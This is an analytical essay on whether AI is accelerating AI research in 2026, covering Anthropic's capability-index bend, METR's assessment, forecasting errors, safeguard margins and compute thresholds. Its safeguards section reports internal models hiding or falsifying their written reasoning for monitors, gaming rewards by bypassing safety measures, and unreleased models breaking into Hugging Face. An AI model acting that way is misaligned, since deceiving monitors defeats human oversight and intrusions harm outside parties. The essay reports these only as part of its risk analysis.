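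Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a one-time boost from AI would fade. Before AI helped much, each improvement was harder to find than the last, and companies kept a steady pace by hiring more people and buying more compute. A boost from AI brings a company to the harder problems sooner, before its staff and compute have grown to match. To keep up the faster pace without buying compute faster, the company needs AI's contribution to keep growing.

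Suppose a company takes a year to make a certain amount of progress, called one step. Each step takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, but the company's staff and compute together also grow 1.5-fold a year, so every step takes 12 months. If AI then doubles the speed of research, the next step takes six months. How long later steps take depends on how much AI's contribution grows with each one.

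| Growth in AI's contribution per step | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 months | 7.3 | 8.6 | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| 1.2× | 6.0 months | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| 1.6× | 6.0 months | 4.6 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 2.6 |

With no further growth, the pace drifts back towards one step a year. At 1.2× it settles at about 6.6 months a step. At 1.6×, AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty of the work, and every step is shorter than the last. For the loop to run away like this, each step has to multiply the speed of research by more than it multiplies the difficulty.

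In the 1.2× case, the line is almost straight and about twice as steep as before. A doubling that had nothing to do with AI would produce a similar line, so the slope alone is not enough to tell whether AI is responsible.

### The bend at Mythos Preview

Anthropic first reported a bend in April 2026, in its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview. The card introduced Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, fitted to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic kept only the Claude models that set a new record and fitted two line segments to their scores, placing the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn. The later segment was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on where the break was placed.

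The range is wide because the later segment is short. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, but that later segment covers only two months and two models.

A single jump would produce ratios like these even if the trend hadn't changed. By Anthropic's later calculation, Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above an old trend of 13.6 points a year. A jump of that size would make the slope look 3.6 times as steep over the two months since Opus 4.6, and 2.1 times as steep over the four and a half months since Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.7, announced days after Mythos Preview, was only about 1 point above the old trend. That fits a jump specific to Mythos Preview, although Opus 4.7 is a cheaper model and probably came too early to benefit much from Mythos Preview's help.

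The size of the jump is also uncertain. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so only a few were useful for estimating its score, and a different but reasonable selection could have changed the estimate. When Anthropic varied its data and methods, the bend remained but its size changed a lot.

Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused a doubling. Staff interviewed the people behind the gains they could identify, and those people credited human research done without significant help from the models of the time. The company called this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support publicly, because the details were commercially sensitive. It also noted that any AI help behind the bend must have come from earlier, weaker models. When staff claimed that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own, the contribution usually turned out to be smaller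 than they had first thought, or reliable work on an idea that a person had specified.

Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI (the geometric mean of their answers). Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of overall progress, because new ideas also need compute to test them at scale, and that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the observed productivity gain. That calculation depends on how strongly progress responds to research labour, and Anthropic didn't publish the figure it used.

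### Outside readings in the spring

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd estimated that Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index. Outside estimates using Epoch AI's own index put the model roughly on trend. Todd's best guess was that the results differ because Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, which use the skills that matter most for a research feedback loop.

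Todd thought the most likely explanations were a fluke, perhaps because Anthropic was catching up after lagging on Epoch's index, and an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggested it was about five times as large. A company can't repeat such a large increase every few months, so this explanation implies a one-off gain. Todd didn't rule out that models were picking up general agentic skills, which would keep progress on long tasks accelerating. But he doubted that AI had already made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to cause the jump.

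That doubt rested partly on what people mean by "four times as productive". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, AI would have to be as useful as having every employee talk, think, write and code at four times normal speed, which Redwood thought very unlikely. Todd cites a productivity multiplier of 1.6, estimated by Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, and reckons that it would speed up AI progress by a factor of about 1.2. An earlier METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them, which is a good reason to discount the survey.

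But the threshold for concern is lower than full automation. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from models automating research. But METR judged the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic hadn't accounted for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could replace researchers. Anthropic considered that possibility in the April system card and called it unlikely by default, but its main evidence was still that Mythos Preview didn't seem close to replacing the company's research staff, especially senior staff.

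### METR's assessment in November

By the autumn there were more models to measure. METR, an outside group, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. Lorica notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

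METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that the pace of improvement on clearly specified tasks had doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or near 3.

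Adding models from other developers lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the older scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration is only a correction.

If METR's tentative figure of 80% for AI's share is right, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck to progress, such as a shortage of compute or data. AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

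Readers can't check the attribution because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the material could help other AI developers. The redactions include the estimates of algorithmic progress, which an outsider would most need to test the 80% figure, along with key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Even the full evidence did not settle the matter for METR, which says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Chan and Huamani mention some disagreement within the team.

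METR's judgement still deserves some weight. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the evidence changed their minds. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

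Cotra believes that Anthropic has crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company defines as twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### A single doubling from reinforcement learning

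The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation: each laboratory's rate of progress doubled once, when it scaled up reinforcement learning. Anthropic's bend would then be the same break that appeared across the industry in 2024, but later. This would explain why the ratio shrinks to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, since a late start affects one company's trend much more than the industry's. If this explanation is right, the slope won't double again.

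Others had expected such a boost to run out. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that reinforcement learning was rapidly catching up with pretraining in scale, and that if the boost ended soon, it would move the long-run trend forward by less than a year in total. *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, estimated that the length of tasks models can complete was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending.

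METR's findings count against this as a full explanation. Its staff saw figures for training compute in each area, including reinforcement learning, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. This evidence isn't quite decisive, because total compute can grow steadily while more of it goes to reinforcement learning, and better training tasks can raise scores without extra compute.

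The timing is a bigger problem for the idea. If reinforcement learning's share of training compute is already near its limit, its boost should be fading. Yet according to Mowshowitz, adding Anthropic's most recent internal models raised the estimated slope ratio from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Another year of data would be a much better test, since a temporary doubling looks the same as a steady one until it starts to fade.

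### The share that belongs to research compute

METR ruled out training compute, but researchers also use compute to test ideas, and that is a separate quantity. Tadepalli's model, which puts AI's share of the acceleration at under half, includes it. The speed of research is

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45,

where labour is the total amount of research work, including AI's contribution, and compute is what researchers have for experiments. It makes sense to measure both relative to the amounts that would have kept progress at its old pace.

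Suppose progress has doubled. If compute for experiments has only kept up with the old pace, labour must rise by a factor of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, to account for the whole doubling. If research compute is instead 2.2 times what the old pace required, it contributes a factor of 2.2^0.45, or about 1.43. Labour has to supply the remaining factor of 1.40, which requires only 1.85 times as much labour. On a logarithmic scale, labour then accounts for 49% of the doubling, and AI's share is lower if some of the extra labour came from hiring.

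The 2.2 is invented, and Anthropic has not published the real figure. The share of the gain credited to AI also depends on how one counts. In this example, removing AI's contribution would lower the speed from 2 to 1.43, which is 57% of the gain. Adding AI's contribution without the extra compute would raise the speed from 1 to 1.40, which is 40% of the gain. Because the two inputs multiply, neither has a fixed share. The difference between METR's 80% and Tadepalli's "under half" may therefore overstate how much they disagree about what happened.

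Anthropic may have bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, as Tadepalli suggests. If so, the purchase is part of the feedback loop, and AI deserves some of the credit. But a loop that depends on chips and power, which take money and time to obtain, can't speed up as freely as one that runs on software alone, and that difference matters more for a forecast than the percentage does.

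The larger disagreement is about how strongly progress responds to labour. The figures for Anthropic and Todd in this table come from fitting a power law to the numbers they gave.

| Estimate | Labour speed-up needed to double progress | Progress if labour speeds up fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | about 40× | 1.3× |
| Todd | about 6× | 1.7× |
| Cotra | 4× to 9× | 1.5× to 2.0× |
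| Tadepalli | 3.5× | 2.1× |

Cotra estimates how much research labour would have to speed up to double the growth of overall capability. Capability depends on training compute as well as on better algorithms, so doubling its growth through algorithms alone means finding algorithmic improvements two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter about equally in finding them, the labour speed-up has to be the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra thinks the figure needed today is about 10, because the easier ideas have already been found.

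The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in April would have doubled progress under Tadepalli's exponent, but raised it by less than a third under Anthropic's own. The company's confidence that AI had not caused the bend therefore depended heavily on its own exponent, which is unpublished and at the low end of the range. But the staff's estimate of the gain was probably too high. A gain of 1.6 times, Greenblatt's figure, would have multiplied progress by only 1.3 even under Tadepalli's exponent, so Anthropic was probably right that AI had not caused the bend as of April.

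The case that AI-assisted research was bending the trend had become stronger by the autumn. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff informally reported a roughly 12-fold speed-up from internal models, close to the factor of 10 that Cotra's reasoning requires. Under Tadepalli's formula, however, a 12-fold increase in labour alone would make progress almost four times as fast, well above anything METR measured. Either the staff still overestimate the speed-up, or progress depends less on labour than the formula assumes.

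A less subjective measure is the amount of code that staff merge each day, which Anthropic reported was eight times the 2021–2024 level in the second quarter of 2026. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues partly disagree, concludes from this that coding agents alone had at least doubled researchers' effective output. That conclusion depends on each line being worth as much as before and the code being no more verbose, which is doubtful when AI writes most of it.

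### A jump with a smaller change of slope

METR fitted two connected lines, which can't represent a sudden jump. dprkay (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, added a jump when redrawing METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform*. dprkay expected a substantial jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a moderate acceleration as Anthropic began to use the model internally. When dprkay left out the smaller Sonnet models, a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the points quite well. The ratio rose to 1.69 when dprkay allowed ten weeks for researchers to start benefiting from Mythos Preview.

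This describes the data better than a jump alone. Mowshowitz had thought the public models could reasonably be read as showing a jump at Mythos Preview with no later change of pace, but the internal models rule that out because they keep rising faster than the old trend. It is harder to say whether the jump is needed at all. A larger model would be the natural cause, but METR's finding on training compute seems to make that unlikely. dprkay suggests that the jump and METR's finding could be compatible, because Mythos Preview may have been on trend for compute while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 used much less than the trend implies.

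The choice affects the explanation more than the forecasts. METR's faster trend is about 29 points a year, which puts the old one near 15. A slope 1.63 times as steep as the old one would be about 25 points a year, so the forecasts would differ by only about 4 points after twelve months. Both slopes are much steeper than the old trend, and a past jump does not explain why the slope afterwards is higher.

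AI is one possible explanation for the remaining slope, but there are others. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 a year. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring as a major cause. One of the eleven favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted, disclosing only that it was not AI. The cheaper Opus models have lately improved even faster than the Mythos line, at about 35 points a year, and would soon overtake it if that rate continued. dprkay attributes part of their improvement to Anthropic training them on the larger models' output, and that part would end once they caught up.

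dprkay's own conclusion is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2. If so, the trend has steepened more than once in a year, as the feedback loop predicts and a single doubling does not. But the error bars on the individual scores are large enough that a single straight line through the true values, or a smooth curve, remains possible.

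## The argument that a steeper curve will be misjudged

A lasting change in slope matters most if the people who build, test and regulate AI models recognise it too late. The argument that they will do so has five premises.

1. A steeper curve appears first inside a laboratory, in a few ambiguous points.
2. People extend the old trend by default.
3. Companies put a new model to large-scale use before anyone has finished testing what it can do.
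4. Developers size their safeguards for the old trend.
5. Competition rewards a company for going on before anyone knows whether the slope has changed.

If premises 1 and 2 are true, people would misjudge a steeper curve, and if premises 3 to 5 are also true, that mistake would be harmful. Some of the premises have more evidence than others, and the claim about safeguards has the least.

### What a laboratory sees first

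OpenAI kept its loss series internal until 22 November 2026, nine months after the break in METR's fit. Pachocki wrote that publishing it took some consideration because it shows competitors more clearly where the company stands. Any leading developer has the same reason to keep such a chart private. Insiders also see later points on the curve. OpenAI's unreleased model has a loss 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, which is 16 months of progress at the old rate of 0.022 a year but about two months at the new rate of 0.156 a year.

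Even insiders would have had little evidence of a steeper trend at first. In February 2025, GPT-4.5 came out with a loss 0.026 below that of o3, which was released two months later, and no new trend followed. On the two lines that Cotra and Denain fitted, the new trend takes more than two months after the break to fall that far below the old one. A researcher could reasonably have taken the first low loss of 2026 for another exception like GPT-4.5.

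Whether the trend appears to have changed also depends on the measure. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note of 5 December on why OpenAI's perplexity data break trend while two capability indices, the ECI and the MCI, do not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Anthropic's own index did bend, but METR's chart of it may have fewer independent points than it appears to. dprkay noticed that two of the internal models share dates with public ones, and believes each pair is two versions of one pretrained model. The scores within a pair differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate.

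Laboratories have a partial answer to this, because they can train small models with each new method and forecast the loss of a large one, often accurately, without waiting for finished products. But a company can forecast loss well over the range it has tested and still be wrong beyond it, as Kaplan's rule for model size showed. The premise therefore holds for regulators and outside testers, who see the data late and in small amounts. It holds only partly for the company itself, which can run more experiments when its first points are ambiguous.

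### Which trend people extend

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, did worst, along with the general public.

| Forecasters | Todd's verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | much too slow | expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026; they reached $100 billion by July |
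| General public | much too slow | expected less than 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026; models reached 53% a year earlier |
| AI experts | better, but too slow | in a December 2024 survey, the median date for AI solving a major open mathematical problem was about 2054; it solved one in 2026 |
| Todd | better than most, but too slow | expected 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026; models reached 94% by September |
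| AI company leaders | slightly too optimistic | what they expected within six months mostly took six to 18 |

Some of Todd's own forecasts have been accurate. Most forecasters expected models to manage three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and models reached that level in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which still looked on track in October. Of Todd's five formal forecasts, three fell within the stated range and two were much too slow.

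In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a pace halfway between the old one and the new one, and blames many of the early misses on this. Epoch AI's index rose by 8.3 points a year before the 2024 break and 15.5 afterwards, so the midpoint is 11.9. After 18 months, a forecaster using the midpoint would be 5.4 points too low, or about four months behind.

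Forecasting the midpoint between the two trends is reasonable if they are equally likely, because it minimises the expected squared error, but the forecast will be too low whenever the faster trend holds. The misses are also less independent than they look, since forecasts of revenue, coding and mathematics all depended partly on whether one trend would continue. "Almost everyone was too slow" therefore describes something closer to one error than to hundreds of separate ones. Todd also admits to not having fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. This is better evidence of a bias, because that mistake would make forecasts too low even without a change of trend.

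The AI Futures Project's case is harder to explain away, because its forecasters expected AI to speed up its own development and modeled how that would happen. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had become only slightly earlier and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

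Less than three months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the authors now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

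This is the best evidence for the premise, since people who were looking for an acceleration still underestimated it. But it also shows how quickly forecasters can adopt a new trend. The largest influence on the revision was one report about one company, and METR would not have been surprised if the true overall speed-up were 1.3 times instead of 2. The 1.7 is roughly 2^0.8, which corresponds to attributing 80% of the doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale. With an overall speed-up of 1.3, the same calculation gives 1.2. The group's simpler extrapolations also disagree, with dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and its preliminary search for what had gone wrong in the model reached no strong conclusion.

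If the frontier's pace had doubled twice, it would now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, and *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that it isn't. If Anthropic's curve steepened only because the 2024 speed-up reached the company late, anyone who extends the new line as if the whole industry had sped up again is making the opposite mistake.

Forecasters have made that mistake before. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he had seen a good case for much larger reinforcement learning runs driving very fast progress in 2025, which could have led to models completing eight-hour tasks half the time by August. Instead, progress sped up without a leap, as the length of tasks that models could complete doubled about every 135 days, compared with about 210 historically. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous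 site AI Forecast Ledger, tracks the most prominent public predictions and had settled five by September. Four were too optimistic about the pace of progress, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The sample is very small and biased toward prominent predictions, but it fits Todd's finding that company leaders leaned optimistic.

The record, including the "wall" reports of late 2024, supports a weaker premise than the original. Forecasters took the steeper trend of 2024 into account, but most gave it too little weight. One episode is not enough to show that they will do the same next time.

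### Use before testing

Tests require more effort as models take on longer work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) use METR's tests of public models to report that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The tasks in ByteDance's EdgeBench, for example, represent about 7,700 hours of expert effort, or nearly four years of full-time work for one person.

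Companies don't wait for such tests before using a model themselves. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. It reports that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and one of OpenAI's helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Unreleased models also caused some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

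The same reporting is evidence against the premise as it applies to the public. Mills reports that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, that the companies have struggled to make them safe enough, and that staff are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models. Here, doubts about safety are delaying wide use. Mills doesn't say how many employees share these doubts, and people alarmed enough to talk to a reporter are unlikely to be typical, but the companies also describe caution about releases in their statements.

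The premise therefore holds for internal use at the companies but is weak for public release. Internal use matters because a model that writes code and proposes experiments can speed up the development of its successor even if it has no customers, and a model with access to outside systems can break into them during a test. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

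### Safeguards and the time they take

The fourth premise holds only if safeguards fall short because someone planned for the wrong slope. Mills gives good evidence that safeguards are falling short. Researchers used to catch bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Models trained by reinforcement learning also get better at gaming their rewards, which can mean bypassing a safety measure to score higher.

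Neither problem comes from a bad forecast. A model that can mislead its monitors can do so whether it took six months or six years to build. Some of the people Mills quotes think researchers can solve the control problem, while others want companies to stop training new models. They disagree about how hard the problem is, not about when the models will arrive. This is weak evidence that developers designed their safeguards for the old trend.

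Developers can also tie safeguards to what each model can do instead of relying on the trend. A model that can break into a hardened network gets the strictest controls, regardless of when it is developed. But strong safeguards take time to build, so the developer needs a warning level set well below the dangerous level of capability.

Suppose new security takes a year to install. At OpenAI's old rate, the loss falls by 0.022 a year, so a company could start installing it when its loss was 0.022 above the level it was worried about. At the recent rate, that margin would last only about seven weeks. To have a full year, the company would have to start when its loss was 0.156 above that level, which is slightly more than the whole fall from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra on OpenAI's scale.

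A rule based on tested abilities still relies on a forecast, which is implicit in the size of its safety margin. The arithmetic makes the premise plausible, but proving it would require evidence of the margins companies use.

### What a company loses by waiting

The steeper the curve, the further a company falls behind if it stops to check. If two equally advanced companies are both lowering their loss by 0.022 a year and one stops for three months, it falls behind by about 0.006. At 0.156 a year, it falls behind by 0.039, slightly more than the whole improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Evidence that the slope has changed therefore also gives each company a reason to keep going, unless its rivals stop too.

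The rewards for leading are large. In the AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario, which described an unusually fast takeoff, the biggest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The lead can also change when a company's slope changes. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI overtook its rivals by speeding up in 2024, and Anthropic caught up when it sped up later.

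Some employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Their fear is not evidence of what the executives will do, and the companies' actions so far are mixed. Anthropic has delayed pretraining a model to allow more time for security, while an OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. OpenAI also helped competitors by publishing its losses, which Don't Worry About the Vase says came at "a real cost to itself".

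The premise accurately describes the incentives, but that doesn't mean companies always give in to them. Still, a few months of restraint can't show how they would behave if a rival were about to overtake them.

### Being wrong in either direction

Suppose a company's models have a loss of 0.76, and the company wants new safeguards in place by the time the loss falls to 0.70, the start of the next window on Pachocki's ladder. The company has about 2.7 years at METR's old rate of 0.022 a year, but under five months at the recent rate of 0.156.

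If the recent fall was a catch-up after years of neglect, the five-month estimate is wrong. The old rate would also be wrong, because it covers the years when OpenAI was falling behind on pretraining. The average from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.041 a year, gives about 18 months. The table shows when the safeguards would be ready relative to when the company needs them.

| The company plans for | Loss falls by 0.022 a year | Loss falls by 0.041 a year | Loss falls by 0.156 a year |
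|---|---|---|---|
| 0.022 a year | on time | 15 months late | 28 months late |
| 0.041 a year | 15 months early | on time | 13 months late |
| 0.156 a year | 28 months early | 13 months early | on time |

Planners who assume the old rate will act late even if the catch-up explanation is correct. Assuming the recent rate means they never act late, but they could bring in restrictions more than two years before anyone needs them.

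Which risk is worth taking depends on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability that the loss keeps falling at the recent rate, and suppose the only alternative is the old rate. Let a be the cost of each month that the safeguards are early and b the cost of each month that they are late. Planning for the old rate has an expected cost of 28pb, and planning for the recent rate has an expected cost of 28(1 − p)a. The company should plan for the recent rate if

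p > a/(a + b).

If being a month late is nine times as bad as being a month early, a 10% chance that the steep line continues is enough to justify planning for it. If the two are equally bad, the chance must be above 50%.

The loss from acting early, *a*, varies a great deal between measures. It is small for better protection against model theft, which is useful whether or not the curve is steep. It is large for withholding a useful product, because people go without its benefits every month. The same uncertain chart can therefore justify the first measure and not the second. False alarms may also make people take the next warning less seriously, which the formula leaves out.

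The formula treats every month of delay as equally bad. But the damage might all come in the first week, from one stolen model or one attack, or there might be none. Nobody knows b well, and nobody can work it out from the loss, because the loss doesn't show which abilities will appear at 0.70.

### Whether institutions set the pace

A steep capability curve matters less if its effects arrive slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace of social transformation is limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast capability improves. In medicine, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. If they are right, misjudging the curve by a year or two might change little outside AI laboratories, and institutions would have time to notice and adapt.

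The idea comes from the Knight First Amendment Institute's April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly rather than stall, so OpenAI's falling loss doesn't refute them. A few months after the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that anyone won over by disappointment with GPT-5 might have misunderstood the thesis.

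Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The same forecasters badly underestimated its progress in mathematics.

Evidence from inside the AI companies also suggests that benchmark trends overstate the length of real tasks that models can complete. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of real tasks that models complete at OpenAI and Google with lengths extrapolated from benchmarks. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's. If both lengths grew at the same rate, a 33-fold gap would mean that real tasks lag by about five doublings, or 22 months at the rate Greenblatt gives for 2025. Naam finds that OpenAI's gap grew between June and October, which would make the lag longer. However, some of the gap may come from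 the extrapolation, because the benchmark figures were converted from the ECI rather than measured directly.

The institutional argument is much weaker for harms that don't depend on anyone adopting AI. Clinical trials can slow the arrival of a new drug, but no comparable process slows a capable model's attack on a badly defended network. No hospital, regulator or employer had to change how it worked for unreleased models to break into Hugging Face. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central, which means preparing for capable models to be widely available. They don't claim that slow institutions will stop attacks like the Hugging Face break-in.

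AI research is the harder case, because the companies that have to adopt the technology are the ones that build it, and they can change their working methods far faster than a hospital can. Kapoor and colleagues answer that most tests of AI's ability to do research use tasks with easily checked results, while the gap between those tasks and open-ended ones is growing. In their first experiments, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. This is evidence against full automation at the time of the test, but weaker evidence against a speed-up, because an agent that can't write an acceptable paper alone can still run experiments and write code for a researcher who can.

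## Rules for slowing down when the curve steepens

A company or government that can't yet tell whether a curve has steepened can still adopt a rule that gives it time to find out. How well the rule works depends on what it measures and why the curve steepened. A developer's models may start improving faster because the developer puts more compute into each training run, finds better pretraining methods or gets more out of reinforcement learning.

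| Rule | More compute per run | Better pretraining methods | Better reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | triggers sooner | may never trigger | triggers only if total compute rises enough |
| Limit on pretraining loss | triggers sooner | triggers sooner | doesn't trigger |
| Limit on a capability index | triggers sooner | triggers sooner | triggers sooner |
| Waiting period after each new model | applies every time | applies every time | applies every time |

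### Compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then assess the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold on other grounds. In the US, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP, as 机器之心 notes. A big practical advantage of compute is that a developer can calculate it with 6ND before training starts, when there is no model to test.

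The fixed American threshold becomes less effective as the compute needed for a given ability falls. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, that compute has historically fallen by a factor of about 2.1 a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 10^25 in three years, and a developer could build a model with that ability without crossing the threshold.

The gap opens faster if better methods steepened the curve. If the irreducible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.50 and the exponent is 0.18, the company's effective compute has grown about 15-fold a year since February 2026. If better methods produced all that growth, the same tenfold drop would take ten months instead of three years.

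On 4 December, McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a later clarification that this count includes reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) also reports McCandlish's point that a rule based on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation.

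Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, the figure the EU already uses. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible, since companies rarely ask for rules that would burden them most. But a tenfold cut offsets only three years of progress at the historical rate, so lawmakers would have to keep lowering the threshold.

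The word "most" allows exceptions, and those may be the models that matter. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods found since then cut the compute needed by a factor of three. If both guesses are right, reproducing Fable 5 today would take about 10^26 FLOP, so a model that strong would only just reach the American threshold.

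A threshold on single training runs also excludes much of the compute a developer uses. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all require it. A company could use far more than 10^26 FLOP to discover a method and then train the resulting model with less than 10^26.

This problem is harder for international agreements. As backslashN describes it, a proposal called Plan A would let developers publish their algorithms safely because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than the planners assumed, smaller clusters become dangerous and inspectors have to find more clusters. Another commenter concludes that covert projects would be easier than the planners assumed, and that a pause therefore could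 not last as long.

### Pachocki's common limits

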